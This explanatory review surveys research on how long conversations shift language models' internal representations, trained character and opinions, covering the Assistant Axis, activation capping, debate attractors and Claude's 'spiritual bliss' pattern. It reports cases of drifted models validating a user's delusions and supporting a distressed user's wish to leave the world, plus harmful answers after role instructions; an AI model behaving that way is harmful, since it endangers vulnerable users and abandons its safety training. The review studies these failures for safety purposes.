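A very short prompt, which told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave two examples of reversed answers, was enough to turn the margin negative. A simple explanation is that the direction may track the answer the model is supposed to give rather than the truth. The researchers therefore trained a new classifier that also had to work on opposite-day prompts, and used it in their later experiments.

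They then replayed two finished conversations as if the model had taken part in them. In one, an AI discussed whether it was conscious. In the other, an AI described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. The margin stayed roughly the same for general science questions but became negative for questions about each conversation's topic. The model's own answers changed in the same way.

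| Questions | Correct with no conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| The model's identity | 90% | 87% | 63% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% | not tested |
| Chakras | 78% | not tested | 0% |

Gemma had not written either conversation. But when the researchers held a similar conversation about consciousness with Gemma itself, the margin changed in much the same way. In this case, it made little difference whether the model had written its side of the context.

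Length doesn't seem to be the main cause. The researchers also had another model write a ten-page story about a civilisation inside the sun. Placed in the context as Gemma's answer to a request for fiction, the story hardly changed the margin. In a scripted argument between two AIs, the margin swung back and forth as the model took each side in turn. At the end of the chakra conversation, a single exchange in which the model criticised its earlier answers undid much of the change.

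Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the representations follow the role the model is playing and that its knowledge has not changed. The quick reversals fit this explanation well. If it is right, a one-line instruction to play a believer in chakras might have the same effect as the whole conversation, but the experiments do not settle this.

The study covers only a few conversations. The change was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and nearly absent in the 4-billion version, perhaps because the smallest model follows long contexts less well. Because the researchers measured activations after an answer was in place, they could not show that this direction influences which answer the model chooses.

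### Does a direction from short prompts keep its effect?

Researchers usually find directions with short prompts and then use them in other contexts. Bigelow and colleagues' steering experiments suggest this can work well. They computed steering vectors from single questions, and a fixed value of *a* described the vectors' effect in prompts with 0 to 128 examples. The effect on the log-odds was the same throughout, but the effect on behaviour depended on the number of examples. In the invented example above, steering that adds 2 to the log-odds raises the probability by less than 2 percentage points with no examples, but by 38 points with 63.

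When the researchers recomputed the vector with even one example added to the prompt, it was much longer and pointed in a clearly different direction. After they scaled this new vector to the length of the original, which came from single questions, it steered the model less effectively than the original did. They have no explanation for this. The result does show that a direction can keep its influence on a model even when the same procedure, repeated in a longer context, would find a different one.

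The context can also reverse the effect of steering along a direction. Lampinen and colleagues found a second direction, at the token just before the answer. With no conversation in the context, steering along it made the model more likely to say "yes". After the chakra conversation, the same steering made the model more likely to say "no" to questions about chakras. After the consciousness conversation, it made the model more likely to say "yes", as intended.

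A direction that works in one long context may therefore fail in another of similar length. Checking it with general-knowledge questions might not reveal this failure, because the margin on those questions held up in the same conversations that reversed the margin on questions about the topic under discussion.

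## Do models drift from their trained character and values in long conversations?

In a many-shot attack, the attacker designs the whole context to get around the model's training, but persona drift can happen without anyone intending it. Lu and colleagues used their Assistant Axis to look for drift in several common kinds of conversation. They found that models do move away from their trained character, but that this depends much more on the subject than on the number of turns.

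### Building the Assistant Axis

The three models were Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each of the 275 roles, the researchers combined five instructions with the same 240 questions, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work. Another language model judged whether each of the role's 1,200 answers adopted the role fully, partly or not at all. The Assistant Axis runs from the average activations for fully adopted roles to the average for the default character, which answered the same questions with a neutral instruction or none.

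They also looked for the directions along which the roles differ most. Between 4 and 19 directions captured 70 percent of the variation among roles, although the models' activations have thousands of dimensions. In all three models, the direction that captured the most variation ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators and consultants, and the default character was almost at the evaluator end. This direction was close to the Assistant Axis, so the axis reflects a real pattern in how the models represent characters.

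However, in ordinary chats, the directions that distinguish roles explained only 19 to 34 percent of the variation in activations, so a model could change in many other ways without moving along the axis.

### Which conversations cause drift

Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 took turns playing the user. The conversations covered coding, writing, therapy-like support, and philosophical questions about AI. Each area had 100 conversations of up to 15 turns, one for each of 20 topics for five invented users. The tested models had no system prompt.

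The average projection fell slightly in coding and writing conversations but stayed in the normal range, while in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI it fell much further. The pattern appeared in all three models with all three simulated users. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the models close to their default character. Emotional disclosures, demands that the model describe its inner experience, and requests to write in a particular voice moved them away from it.

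Drift can become harmful, as it did in two conversations. In one, a simulated user believed they were awakening Qwen's consciousness. Qwen hedged at first, but later assured the user that they were not losing touch with reality, even though the user's family was worried. In the other, Llama gradually presented itself as a distressed user's special companion and then supported the user's wish to leave the world behind.

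Simulated users may push harder or more consistently than real people. The three models were also well behind the best models of the time, and none reasoned before answering, so the results are weak evidence of how far today's leading models drift.

### The link to harmful answers

Lu and colleagues used conversations of only two turns to test whether a low projection makes harmful answers more likely. In the first turn, the model took on a role and answered an unrelated question. In the second, the user made one of 440 harmful requests. The further a model was from its default character in the first turn, the more often it gave a harmful answer in the second. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so the projection accounted for about 15 to 27 percent of the variation in harmful answers.

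The role also mattered. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the default character, but the model gave harmful answers more often as a demon. Near the Assistant end of the axis, harmful answers were very rare. Leaving the default character seems to make harmful behaviour possible but not inevitable.

The results give no sign that drift takes models beyond the range of projections that short role instructions already cover.

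### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues then tried to prevent drift by setting a minimum projection. Their method, activation capping, changes an activation *h* according to the rule

*h* ← *h* − *v* × min(*h* · *v* − *τ*, 0).

Here *v* is the Assistant Axis (scaled to length 1), *h* · *v* is the projection, and *τ* is the minimum. If the projection is below *τ*, the rule adds just enough of *v* to bring it up to *τ*. Otherwise, the rule changes nothing. For example, suppose *v* = (0.6, 0.8) and *τ* = 3. The activation (2.2, −0.4) has a projection of 1, so the rule adds 2*v* and produces (3.4, 1.2), which has a projection of 3.

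The researchers set *τ* close to the default character's average projection and applied the rule in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 percent on 1,100 prompts that told the model to play a harmful character, and it did not lower scores on four tests of ability. Anthropic's summary reports a reduction of roughly 50 percent. The researchers chose the layers and *τ* partly based on results from these same prompts and tests, so the benefit on new prompts could be smaller.

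That figure is for single prompts, and the evidence that capping helps in long conversations comes from a few case studies. The researchers replayed the conversations described above with the same user messages and the cap in place. Qwen no longer encouraged the user's delusions, and Llama recognised signs of serious distress. This is good evidence that the low projection contributed to the harmful answers. But the later user messages were replies to the uncapped model, and a real user might have responded differently to the capped one.

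### Does the drift build up inside the model?

The projection could fall during a conversation because something builds up in the model's context, or because the user's messages become more unusual. To study this, Lu and colleagues turned about 15,000 user messages into embeddings, lists of numbers that summarise a text's meaning. They used each embedding to predict the projection of the model's next reply.

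The latest message explained between 53 and 77 percent of the variation (*R*²) in the projection, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how much the projection had changed since the previous reply.

The user's message predicted the model's position better than it predicted the change from the previous position. If each message pushed the model a certain distance from wherever it already was, the message should predict the change well, so this result counts against a slow build-up inside the model. It suggests that the model responds largely to what the user has just written.

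A model with no memory of earlier turns could produce both results. Suppose the latest message completely determines the projection, and the projections of successive replies have a correlation of 0.8 because conversations tend to stay on one subject. The change in projection then depends as much on the previous message as on the latest one, but the prediction uses only the latest. The *R*² for the change would be (1 − 0.8)/2, or 0.10.

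However, each message also depends on earlier turns. One simulated user complained that the model was "still hedging", which makes sense only if the model had hedged before. The embedding of such a message contains information about earlier turns, so it could predict the projection even if those turns had caused the drift.

The mix of subjects could also have raised the first *R*², because an embedding easily distinguishes a question about code from an emotional confession, and the models' projections differed between these kinds of conversation. The low *R*² for the change could also have arisen if every turn pushed the model by the same amount, regardless of what the user wrote.

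Sending the last message in a fresh context would distinguish these possibilities. Suppose a model's projection starts at 10 and falls by 1 with each of six messages, ending at 4. The sixth message alone would bring the projection to 4 if the model responds only to the latest message, but only to 9 if each message lowers the projection by 1 from its current value.

### The same question after different histories

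No published study appears to have run this test on the Assistant Axis, although several have compared the same question after different histories.

The test is hard to design because a message can lose its meaning outside its conversation. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a laptop, sets a budget, rejects one model and finally asks, "Which is better?" In a fresh context, the model would not know what to compare. The experimenter could restate the necessary facts, but the new context would still be shorter than the original conversation. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares reasoning quality in full conversations and with fresh prefixes, and warns that the content of the model's earlier replies may not explain the whole difference. A better test would therefore include a harmless conversation of the same length.

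Questions that make sense in any context avoid the first problem. Lampinen and colleagues used such questions, so the preceding conversation about consciousness must have caused the drop in Gemma's accuracy. But they measured factual answers and a truth direction, not how far the model had moved from its default character.

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, came closer to testing the character itself. They used a conversation from Lu and colleagues' work in which Qwen comes to claim that it is conscious. Given this conversation, the model answered "who are you?" ten times and called itself a "ghost in the machine" each time.

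Attention uses a model's stored keys and values to carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The researchers then shifted the keys and values stored for the model's own earlier replies by about 15 percent along the Assistant Axis, without changing the text. After this change, the model called itself a language model all ten times. Another model rated its answers to 12 further questions from 0 to 9 for how far they departed from the default character, and the average rating fell from 5.5 to 2.1.

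The stored activations from earlier replies affected which character the model presented, even though the last question stayed the same. A conversation can therefore have a lasting effect inside the model, even if the latest message has a large influence.

In a second experiment, Beckmann and Butlin capped the activations only while the model was writing. This barely changed the projections while the model read the user's messages. They suggest that the model reconstructs its character for each reply, partly from the activations of its earlier replies, rather than holding it continuously. This could explain why Lu and colleagues found such a strong link with the latest message, and the earlier conversation could still have an effect.

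These results come from one model and one conversation, and Beckmann and Butlin call them preliminary. Editing the stored activations is also a form of steering, so the experiment shows that earlier replies can influence the character but doesn't measure how much they contribute to ordinary drift.

### Attention decay

In an earlier study, *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured how well models keep following their instructions. They had two copies of a model talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt, such as an instruction to always reply in French. They then went back to each round, replaced the latest user message with the same test question, and had the model answer it. A program scored each answer, for instance by estimating how likely it was to be French.

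Across 200 conversations between two copies of Llama 2 70B, the model followed its own instruction less and less and began to follow the other copy's. Because the test question stayed the same within each conversation, the growing history must have caused the decline. However, both speakers were models, and *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) suggests that drift may take a particular form without a human partner.

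Li and colleagues proposed attention decay as the cause. They measured the system prompt's share of attention by adding up the attention weights on its tokens. If attention were spread evenly, a 100-token system prompt would receive 10 percent of it after 1,000 tokens and 5 percent after 2,000. In the attention head they examined in Llama 2 7B, the share instead stayed nearly constant while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply from one turn to the next, a pattern that length alone would not produce.

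Their explanation is geometric. An attention head averages vectors using positive weights, so if the vectors all point in similar directions, their average does too. In two dimensions, for example, if all the arrows point between 20 and 40 degrees, so does their average. In higher dimensions, the corresponding set of directions is called a cone.

Li and colleagues prove that if the instruction's vectors lie in a narrow cone, everything the model writes afterwards stays in nearly the same cone. A user's text can contain vectors that point outside the cone, which widens it, so the instruction fills a smaller part of it. If this were true of real models, users' text would let the model reach new regions of activation space, but the model's own text would not.

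The proof is too idealised to establish that. It leaves out the feedforward networks and assumes that each layer's matrices keep vectors inside the cone, which is most of what it is meant to show. Under another result, randomly chosen user tokens will almost certainly expand the cone to the whole space once there are slightly more than four times as many tokens as dimensions. Llama 2 70B has 8,192 dimensions, so the guarantee starts at about 33,000 tokens, eight times the model's context window. The result also assumes random tokens, and real messages are far from random.

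The researchers tested a remedy called split-softmax, which replaces the instruction's share of attention, *π*, with *π*ᵏ, where *k* is between 0 and 1. With *k* = 0.5, a share of 4 percent becomes 20 percent. Split-softmax made the model follow its instruction better but somewhat lowered its score on a general knowledge test. Repeating the instruction during the conversation also helped and worked better in later rounds. These results show that more attention to the instruction can reduce drift, but they don't show that falling attention caused the drift.

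Repeating an instruction does not always do much to prevent drift. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes 1,200 simulated conversations in which models had to keep up an assigned persona. When the researchers repeated the full persona description at fixed points, the average score still fell from 26.3 to 13.2. Repeating the description or asking the model to reflect on it slowed the decline by 22 to 38 percent, depending on the method. Responding to drift with instructions about specific behaviours slowed it by 87 percent. Repeating the description should have been more effective if the model had simply stopped attending to it.

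Attention decay also cannot directly explain the drift that Lu and colleagues observed, because their models had no system prompt. Developers train the default character into the weights, which don't change as a conversation grows. A better explanation may be that the conversation provides evidence for a different character, as a large number of harmful examples does.

Conversation history can also help maintain a character. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) studied agents with assigned personas. After the researchers removed the system-level text that anchored a persona, the conversation history sometimes sustained the persona and sometimes destabilised it.

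### Does drift level off?

Drift can level off even if every turn adds to it. Suppose a model keeps 80 percent of its deviation at each turn and the conversation adds 1 unit. The deviation rises from 0 to 1, then to 1.8 and 2.44, but it never exceeds 5, because at 5 the model would lose 1 unit per turn, as much as the conversation adds.

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, found levelling of this kind. They used KL divergence to compare the next-token probabilities of three open-weight models with those of GPT-4.1, their reference for keeping to the original goal. KL divergence is zero when two models make identical predictions and grows as their predictions diverge.

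In one task, models had to keep to a format while the user made increasingly incompatible requests. In another, they played customers who were shopping or booking flights. In both tasks, the divergence fluctuated around a stable level. Reminders of the goal lowered the estimated level for Llama 3.1 8B from 20.4 to 17.6.

This is weak evidence about character because the conversations had about ten turns or fewer and the researchers measured whether models kept to a goal. GPT-4.1 also read the same history as the tested model, so a shift that was the same in both models would not have appeared in the divergence.

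Dongre and colleagues also looked for evidence that something counteracts drift. When the divergence was high, it tended to rise less or fall at the next turn. But any quantity that varies randomly around a fixed average does this, since a value well above average is usually followed by a lower one. The pattern therefore shows that the divergence did not keep growing, but not that something in the model corrects drift.

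One of Lu and colleagues' case studies gives a clearer example of recovery. When a user told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading, Qwen's projection dropped. It gradually returned to the normal range when the user asked practical questions, such as how a hobby trader should do research. In half of the attempts, Qwen then refused to help obtain a fake passport, although it had consistently answered earlier unethical requests.

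How easily a model recovers may depend on the character it has drifted into. Beckmann and Butlin cite work by Ududec and colleagues, who found it difficult to bring a model back after a conversation had led it into an "evil" persona. Even when drift levels off, the model may already be giving harmful answers by then.

### Opinions and choices also shift

A model can stay in character and still change its opinions. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions before and after activities such as debating moral dilemmas or safety questions with another model, or reading long political texts. They also measured behaviour by giving the model a task in which each action implied a position.

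| Model | Changed answers after debate | Changed behaviour after debate | Changed answers after reading | Changed behaviour after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 12.2% | 9.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 6.7% | 15.6% |

Some answers might have changed if the researchers had just asked the same questions twice. This probably accounts for little of the change in GPT-5's political answers, since only 1.7 percent of them changed after it did its own research on the web. The debates are harder to interpret because the researchers told each model to take a side, and a model that gave a different answer afterwards may still have been arguing that side.

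Geng and colleagues varied how long one model tried to persuade another, from two to ten rounds. The stated opinions of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 changed early and then settled, while their choices of action kept changing. A test that only measures opinions after a few rounds could miss a later change in behaviour.

The effect of reading more depended on the text. Two conservative works changed more of the models' answers as the amount read increased from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens. With two progressive works, answers that didn't change early usually didn't change later, perhaps because the models' initial answers already leaned progressive.

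The researchers also tried to identify which parts of a text caused these changes. Grok 4 changed its position in 90 percent of cases after reading conservative texts, whether or not the 200 sentences most closely related to each question were masked. They concluded that the broader framing of the text mattered more than specific facts. But this result is tentative, because each figure comes from only 30 combinations of text and question, and masking had inconsistent effects elsewhere.

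### Changed values, a role, or agreement with the user

If a model says after a long conversation that lying is acceptable, it may be agreeing with the user, playing a role or expressing values that have changed within that context. If it is only agreeing, its answer should reverse when a new user takes the opposite view. If it is playing a role, its answer should change when someone ends the scene. If its values have changed, the difference should also appear in unrelated decisions and persist with a new user.

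Sycophancy and drift can both explain the same behavior. Lu and colleagues attributed Qwen's support for the user's delusions to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. But capping the activations stopped that support, which suggests that Qwen became more willing to agree as it moved away from its default character.

Lampinen and colleagues found quick reversals in Gemma's truth direction. Role-play explains these better than a lasting change in values or beliefs, which should not reverse that easily.

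Geng and colleagues showed that conversations change how models act as well as what they say. But the actions concerned the issues discussed and took place in the same context, so a model that was playing a role or agreeing with its partner might have chosen the same actions.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had models play historical figures and measured whether the activations for statements that people of the time believed moved towards the true end of a truth direction. They compared this with emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave maliciously in general.

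According to Beckmann and Butlin, role-play left the representation of truth largely intact, while emergent misalignment changed it more broadly. This suggests that a model can play a convincing character without representing that character's beliefs as true.

This result seems to conflict with Lampinen and colleagues' finding that a conversation could reverse the truth direction for questions on its topic. The studies could disagree because they used different subjects and fitted their truth directions differently. Sturgeon and colleagues also found that emergent misalignment rotated the truth direction so much that they had to fit a new one for each misaligned model.

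Checking whether a model still refuses harmful requests may be a more practical test. Beckmann and Butlin describe work by Berczi and Kim in which an assistant playing Voldemort still refused such requests, but a model that had adopted the character more deeply did not. For safety, whether a model keeps refusing while in a role may matter more than whether its values have really changed.

These conversations don't change the model's weights, so a new conversation starts with the trained character again, unless the service carries over text from earlier ones as memory.

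### What OpenAI has reported and changed

According to OpenAI's August 2025 statement about long conversations, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions an intention to self-harm, but give an answer that violates its safeguards after many more messages. The company attributed this to a partial breakdown of the model's safety training. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, OpenAI said it would start sending some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model that follows safety guidelines more consistently.

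In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* reported that an update had reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80 percent. This reduction is relative, so if 10 percent of responses had been unsatisfactory before, 2 to 3.5 percent would remain so.

OpenAI's figure of more than 95 percent reliability in longer conversations dates from the same update. If each reply independently had a 95 percent chance of being reliable, a conversation with 20 sensitive replies would contain at least one failure about 64 percent of the time. However, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the company built its new mental health tests around cases that earlier models handled badly, so the tests' error rates don't represent average use.

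In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* described a system that detects gradually emerging risks and writes short safety summaries, which can also carry relevant information from one conversation to another. According to the website NeuronFeed, OpenAI's tests on long single conversations showed a 50 percent improvement in safe responses in cases involving suicide and self-harm, and a 16 percent improvement in those involving harm to others. A 50 percent improvement could mean that the rate of safe responses rose from 40 to 60 percent or from 60 to 90 percent.

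The summaries address a different problem from persona drift. A model can keep its trained character and still give a dangerous answer because it fails to connect a remark in the latest message with a warning sign from 50 messages earlier. OpenAI's figures measure only whether the final response was safe, so they can't be used to tell this failure from a change in character.

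## Where do models end up when they mostly read their own or each other's output?

A human user keeps bringing new material into a conversation. When a model reads mostly its own output or another model's, it gets little new material, and its habits have more influence on what comes next. This feedback could lead the model into states it would rarely reach otherwise or keep it repeating itself, and it can do both in one run.

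### Paraphrasing a paraphrase

In one of the simplest loops, a model rewords a text, then rewords the result, and so on. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, ran 15 rounds of this with eight models, mainly on 1,000 English and 400 Chinese sentences. Although there are many ways to reword a sentence, the texts began to alternate between two versions. In one run, GPT-4o-mini called the filibuster, a delaying tactic in the US Senate, a "safeguard" against "dominating the minority" in rounds 7 and 9, and a "protection" against "overpowering the minority" in round 8.

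The researchers measured this with an edit distance *d*, which is 0 for identical texts and 1 for completely different ones. If *T*ᵢ is the text after round *i*, their periodicity score is

*τ* = 1 − average of *d*(*T*ᵢ, *T*ᵢ₋₂).

In English, the reported scores ranged from 0.60 for Llama-3-70B to 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. A text that stopped changing would also score 1, so the score proves alternation only when combined with a comparison of successive rounds. When prompted to vary the grammar, GPT-4o-mini produced texts that differed by 0.33 on average from those two rounds earlier, but by 0.68 from those one round earlier.

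The cycle probably arises because paraphrasing is reversible. If the model most often rewords A as B and B as A, the text alternates between the two. Returning A unchanged would break the instruction, so the cycle needs at least two steps. When the researchers also showed the model the previous version and asked for a text that differed from both, the cycle grew to three steps. Other reversible tasks, such as translating back and forth, also produced two-step cycles.

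The cycles persisted when the researchers alternated between four models or four prompts. Replacing some words with synonyms each round barely weakened them (*τ* fell from 0.77 to 0.73), but swapping words around weakened them more (*τ* fell to 0.62). Making the output more random increased the differences between texts, but the cycle continued until the output became nonsense.

Part of the effect may come from the experiment's design. In each round, the model wrote ten candidates and the researchers kept the most probable one, which favours settling into a cycle. The cycle was weaker when they chose a candidate at random.

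In the standard version of this loop, the model read only the instruction and the latest text. The loop therefore narrows what the model writes even though the context is short and the model's internal states stay within those that short prompts can reach.

### Loops that keep moving

Whether a loop settles depends on the instruction. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, ran two 50-round loops on an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, both starting from the same sentence about music connecting people. In one loop, the model had to make the sentence slightly more fluent and keep its meaning. In the other, it had to summarise the sentence and then negate the main idea in an abstract way. Tacheny used text embeddings to measure how similar the sentences were in meaning, with 1 for the closest match.

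| Loop | Similarity to the previous sentence | Similarity to the first sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | 0.82 to 0.95 | about 0.75 |
| Negation | mostly 0.2 to 0.6 | mostly below 0.2 |

The sentences in the rewriting loop settled into a small region by round 21 and stayed there. Tacheny's method detected no such region for the negation loop. These results fit the paraphrase cycles, because two versions that differ only in synonyms would count as one region of meaning.

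The evidence for endless exploration is weaker. A sentence generally counted as part of a settled region only if its similarity to the previous sentence was at least 0.8. A loop that alternated between an idea and its opposite would fail this test, even though it produced only two ideas. The experiment also covers just one small model and one starting sentence. Still, the large gap between the two loops shows that feedback doesn't always narrow what a model writes.

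### Models debating each other

In conversations between models, unlike in these loops, the whole exchange stays in the context. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* studied 20-turn debates on 20 topics, from the death penalty to Pokémon Go. One speaker supported a position and the other opposed it. The speakers were either copies of the same model (self-play) or different models (mixed play).

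The researchers converted each reply into an embedding of 384 numbers and subtracted the average for its topic, so that what remained depended less on the subject. In self-play, the models' replies started close together and moved apart over the debate, towards regions that differed from model to model. To measure how distinct these regions were, the researchers calculated

*S* = (average squared distance from the model's final replies to those of the nearest other model) / (average squared distance from the model's final replies to their own centre).

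The scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash, and in the paper any score above 1 counts as a sign of separation. But no score can be below 1, because the top of the fraction always includes the model's own spread. Suppose two models have final replies at the same points on a line, −1 and 1. The squared distances between the two sets are 0, 4, 4 and 0, which average 2. Each model's own spread is 1, so the score is 2 even though the two regions are identical.

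Four of the eight models scored below 2. For each of these, the nearest other model's final replies were on average closer to the centre of the model's region than the model's own final replies. A tight cluster can still be distinct from a broad one that surrounds it, but the scores don't show whether that is the case here.

Other checks are better evidence for model-specific regions. Final replies grouped by model weakly, but more than expected by chance, and did not group by topic. The models also separated when both speakers had a neutral role instead of opposite positions. When the researchers repeated selected debates with three random seeds, the runs ended in similar places.

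In the debates, vocabulary became less varied, and GPT, Gemini and Nemotron models repeated much of their wording from turn to turn. But the replies did not become more alike in meaning, and they kept moving away from the original topic. By the final turn, the spread of replies across topics had shrunk by up to 40 percent in three models and grown in the other five.

### Unequal partners

In mixed play, most models ended up somewhere between their own self-play region and their partner's. On a scale where 0 is the point where a model's self-play debates end and 10 is the point where its partner's end, Claude Haiku 4.5 typically ended at about 2.7 and GPT-4.1 nano at about 6.7. Claude Haiku moved least, and its partners generally moved further toward it than it moved toward them, although the difference was too small to be reliable with Qwen 3.5. The figure for GPT-4.1 nano is less informative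 because its only partner was GPT-4o mini.

The pull also affected the style of the replies. Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners began to do the same. In a debate about school uniforms, GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash Lite gradually stopped arguing and began exchanging compliments.

Pairing different models seems to have led them to few places that neither reached in self-play, at least in the text. The mixed pairs' final replies lay well off the line between the two self-play regions, but only about 9 percent further than ordinary variation between topics would predict.

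All these distances are between texts. The researchers didn't record the debating models' activations, so we can't tell from the results whether late turns take a model outside the range of activations that short prompts produce. Text is still a sensible way to compare models, because each model has its own activation space.

### The "spiritual bliss" pattern

The best-known example of this behaviour comes from Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic connected two copies of the model and gave them minimal instructions, such as telling them they had complete freedom. In 90 to 100 percent of the conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They then moved on to effusive gratitude and spiritual or poetic language. By turn 30, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or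 nearly blank messages. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had not trained the model to behave this way.

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* applies the figure of over 90 percent to the whole progression. In the system card, Anthropic gave that figure only for the discussion of consciousness and wrote "most" for the spiritual stage.

Anthropic analysed the words in 200 of these conversations, each 30 turns long. The word "consciousness" appeared in all of them, about 96 times on average. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji, although that emoji appeared in only 16.5 percent of conversations.

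The pattern also occurred in automated safety tests that gave Claude Opus 4 tasks or roles, including harmful ones. About 13 percent of these interactions reached the same state within 50 turns. In one example, the model began by describing a criminal network on the dark web and ended with short lines of Buddhist-style verse.

When Anthropic let the copies end their conversation at any time, they ended it after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but typically stopped before the spiritual stage. The final state therefore depends on forcing the conversation to continue.

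### Do later models do this?

For the 2026 system card of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had each of several models talk to itself in 200 conversations of 30 turns. The bliss pattern appeared in 32 percent of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations and in none by models from the 4.5 generation onwards.

| Model | Common ending | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Spiritual bliss | 32% |
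| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 57% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Circular talk about being unable to finish | 55% |

Traces of the old pattern may remain. In the debate study, Claude Opus 4.5's conversations with itself shifted towards symbolic reflection, even though the speakers had a policy question to argue about.

These conversations thus ended differently across model generations, but they still gradually lost substance. Anthropic observed that the copies sometimes invented a small task to work on together, but the structure this gave the conversation faded within a few turns.

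A human who adds almost nothing can have a similar effect. When a user repeatedly sent Claude Mythos Preview the single word "hi", the model replied with confusion for about seven turns. It then began writing stories, invented newsletters or fun facts, which became more elaborate over 50 to 100 turns. Eventually, its replies shrank to one or two emoji, or to "hi". The feedback first made the output more varied, as each conversation developed its own characters and plot, and only later narrowed it, so a test that stopped after 40 turns would have missed the narrowing.

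### Why do conversations settle?

Repetition can reinforce itself. Wang and colleagues cite work by Xu and colleagues (2022), who found that language models tend to repeat earlier sentences and that this tendency grows as they do so. Suppose that a model has a 50 percent chance of breaking out of a repetition, and that each further repetition halves this chance. The probability that it never breaks out is then

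0.5 × 0.75 × 0.875 × … ≈ 0.29.

If the chance of breaking out stayed at 50 percent, only about one run in a thousand would last even ten repetitions.

Copying explains the long strings of emoji and the repeated compliments well. It explains the paraphrase cycles less well, although Wang and colleagues use it there too. In their standard loop, the model couldn't see earlier rounds, so it couldn't copy from them. A simpler explanation is that each round moves the text towards wording to which the model already assigns high probability. Copying also can't explain all the debates, because Claude and Grok models repeated relatively little of their wording.

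Another possible explanation is that copies of a model amplify a small bias in its character when they talk to each other. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* argues that Anthropic trained Claude to be friendly, compassionate and open-minded, and that Claude ended up with the character of "kind of a hippie". If each copy replies with slightly more warmth and mysticism than it received, a small bias can grow large. For example, a bias that grows by 10 percent per turn doubles in about 7 turns and is 17 times as strong after 30. If a user's practical questions shrink it by 10 percent per turn instead, only 4 percent remains after 30 turns.

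This account fits the gradual progression in Claude Opus 4. It also fits the findings that bliss was less common when the model had a task and did not appear in most conversations that ended after seven turns. But in the neutral-role debates, each model's opinion of the topic settled at its own level instead of becoming increasingly extreme. So any amplification of biases must either affect some traits more than others or reach a limit.

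The blogger nostalgebraist has suggested that the assistant is an incompletely defined fictional character. Developers specify how it should treat users, but say much less about what it is like when no user is present. The model has to fill the gaps with patterns from its training text, where conversations between AIs often turn to consciousness. This could explain why the copies' conversations reach that subject so quickly. But the idea is hard to test, because some pattern in the training text could account for almost any ending.

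The changes in later models are consistent with either of the last two explanations, since new training could have weakened a bias or defined the character more fully. The system card doesn't identify the cause. Slightly steering one copy towards mystical language at the start could help distinguish them. If the bias grows by 10 percent per turn, doubling it at the start should bring each stage forward by about seven turns. If gaps in the character matter more, a fuller description of how the model behaves without a user should have a larger effect.

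### Rare or unreachable?

A loop can move a model into an unusual region and keep it there. In an invented example, a conversation might have a 1 percent chance per turn of entering such a region and, once there, a 0.1 percent chance per turn of leaving.

| Turns | Share of conversations in the unusual region |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 30 | 26% |
| 300 | 88% |

The model reaches fewer kinds of state as conversations go on, because most conversations end in the same kind. A tester using single prompts would see that kind of state only once in a hundred attempts. Feedback can therefore narrow a model's behaviour and still reveal something that ordinary tests miss, without making any new state possible.

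It is uncertain how easily a model can leave these regions. Anthropic stopped its self-conversations after 30 turns, and its system cards don't report how often a new question or a practical task brought the copies out of them. When Lampinen and colleagues replayed a conversation about chakras to Gemma, a single self-critical exchange undid much of the change in the model's representations, so a model may leave easily if someone redirects the conversation.

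None of these studies tried to reach the bliss region with a short prompt and compare the result with a long conversation. The test would take little compute, because the final turns are often very short, and the last ten might total only a few dozen tokens. A researcher could place those turns alone in a new context and see whether the model continued in the same way. With an open-weight model that shows a similar pattern, the researcher could also compare activations and add a third condition, a one-line instruction to play a mystic.

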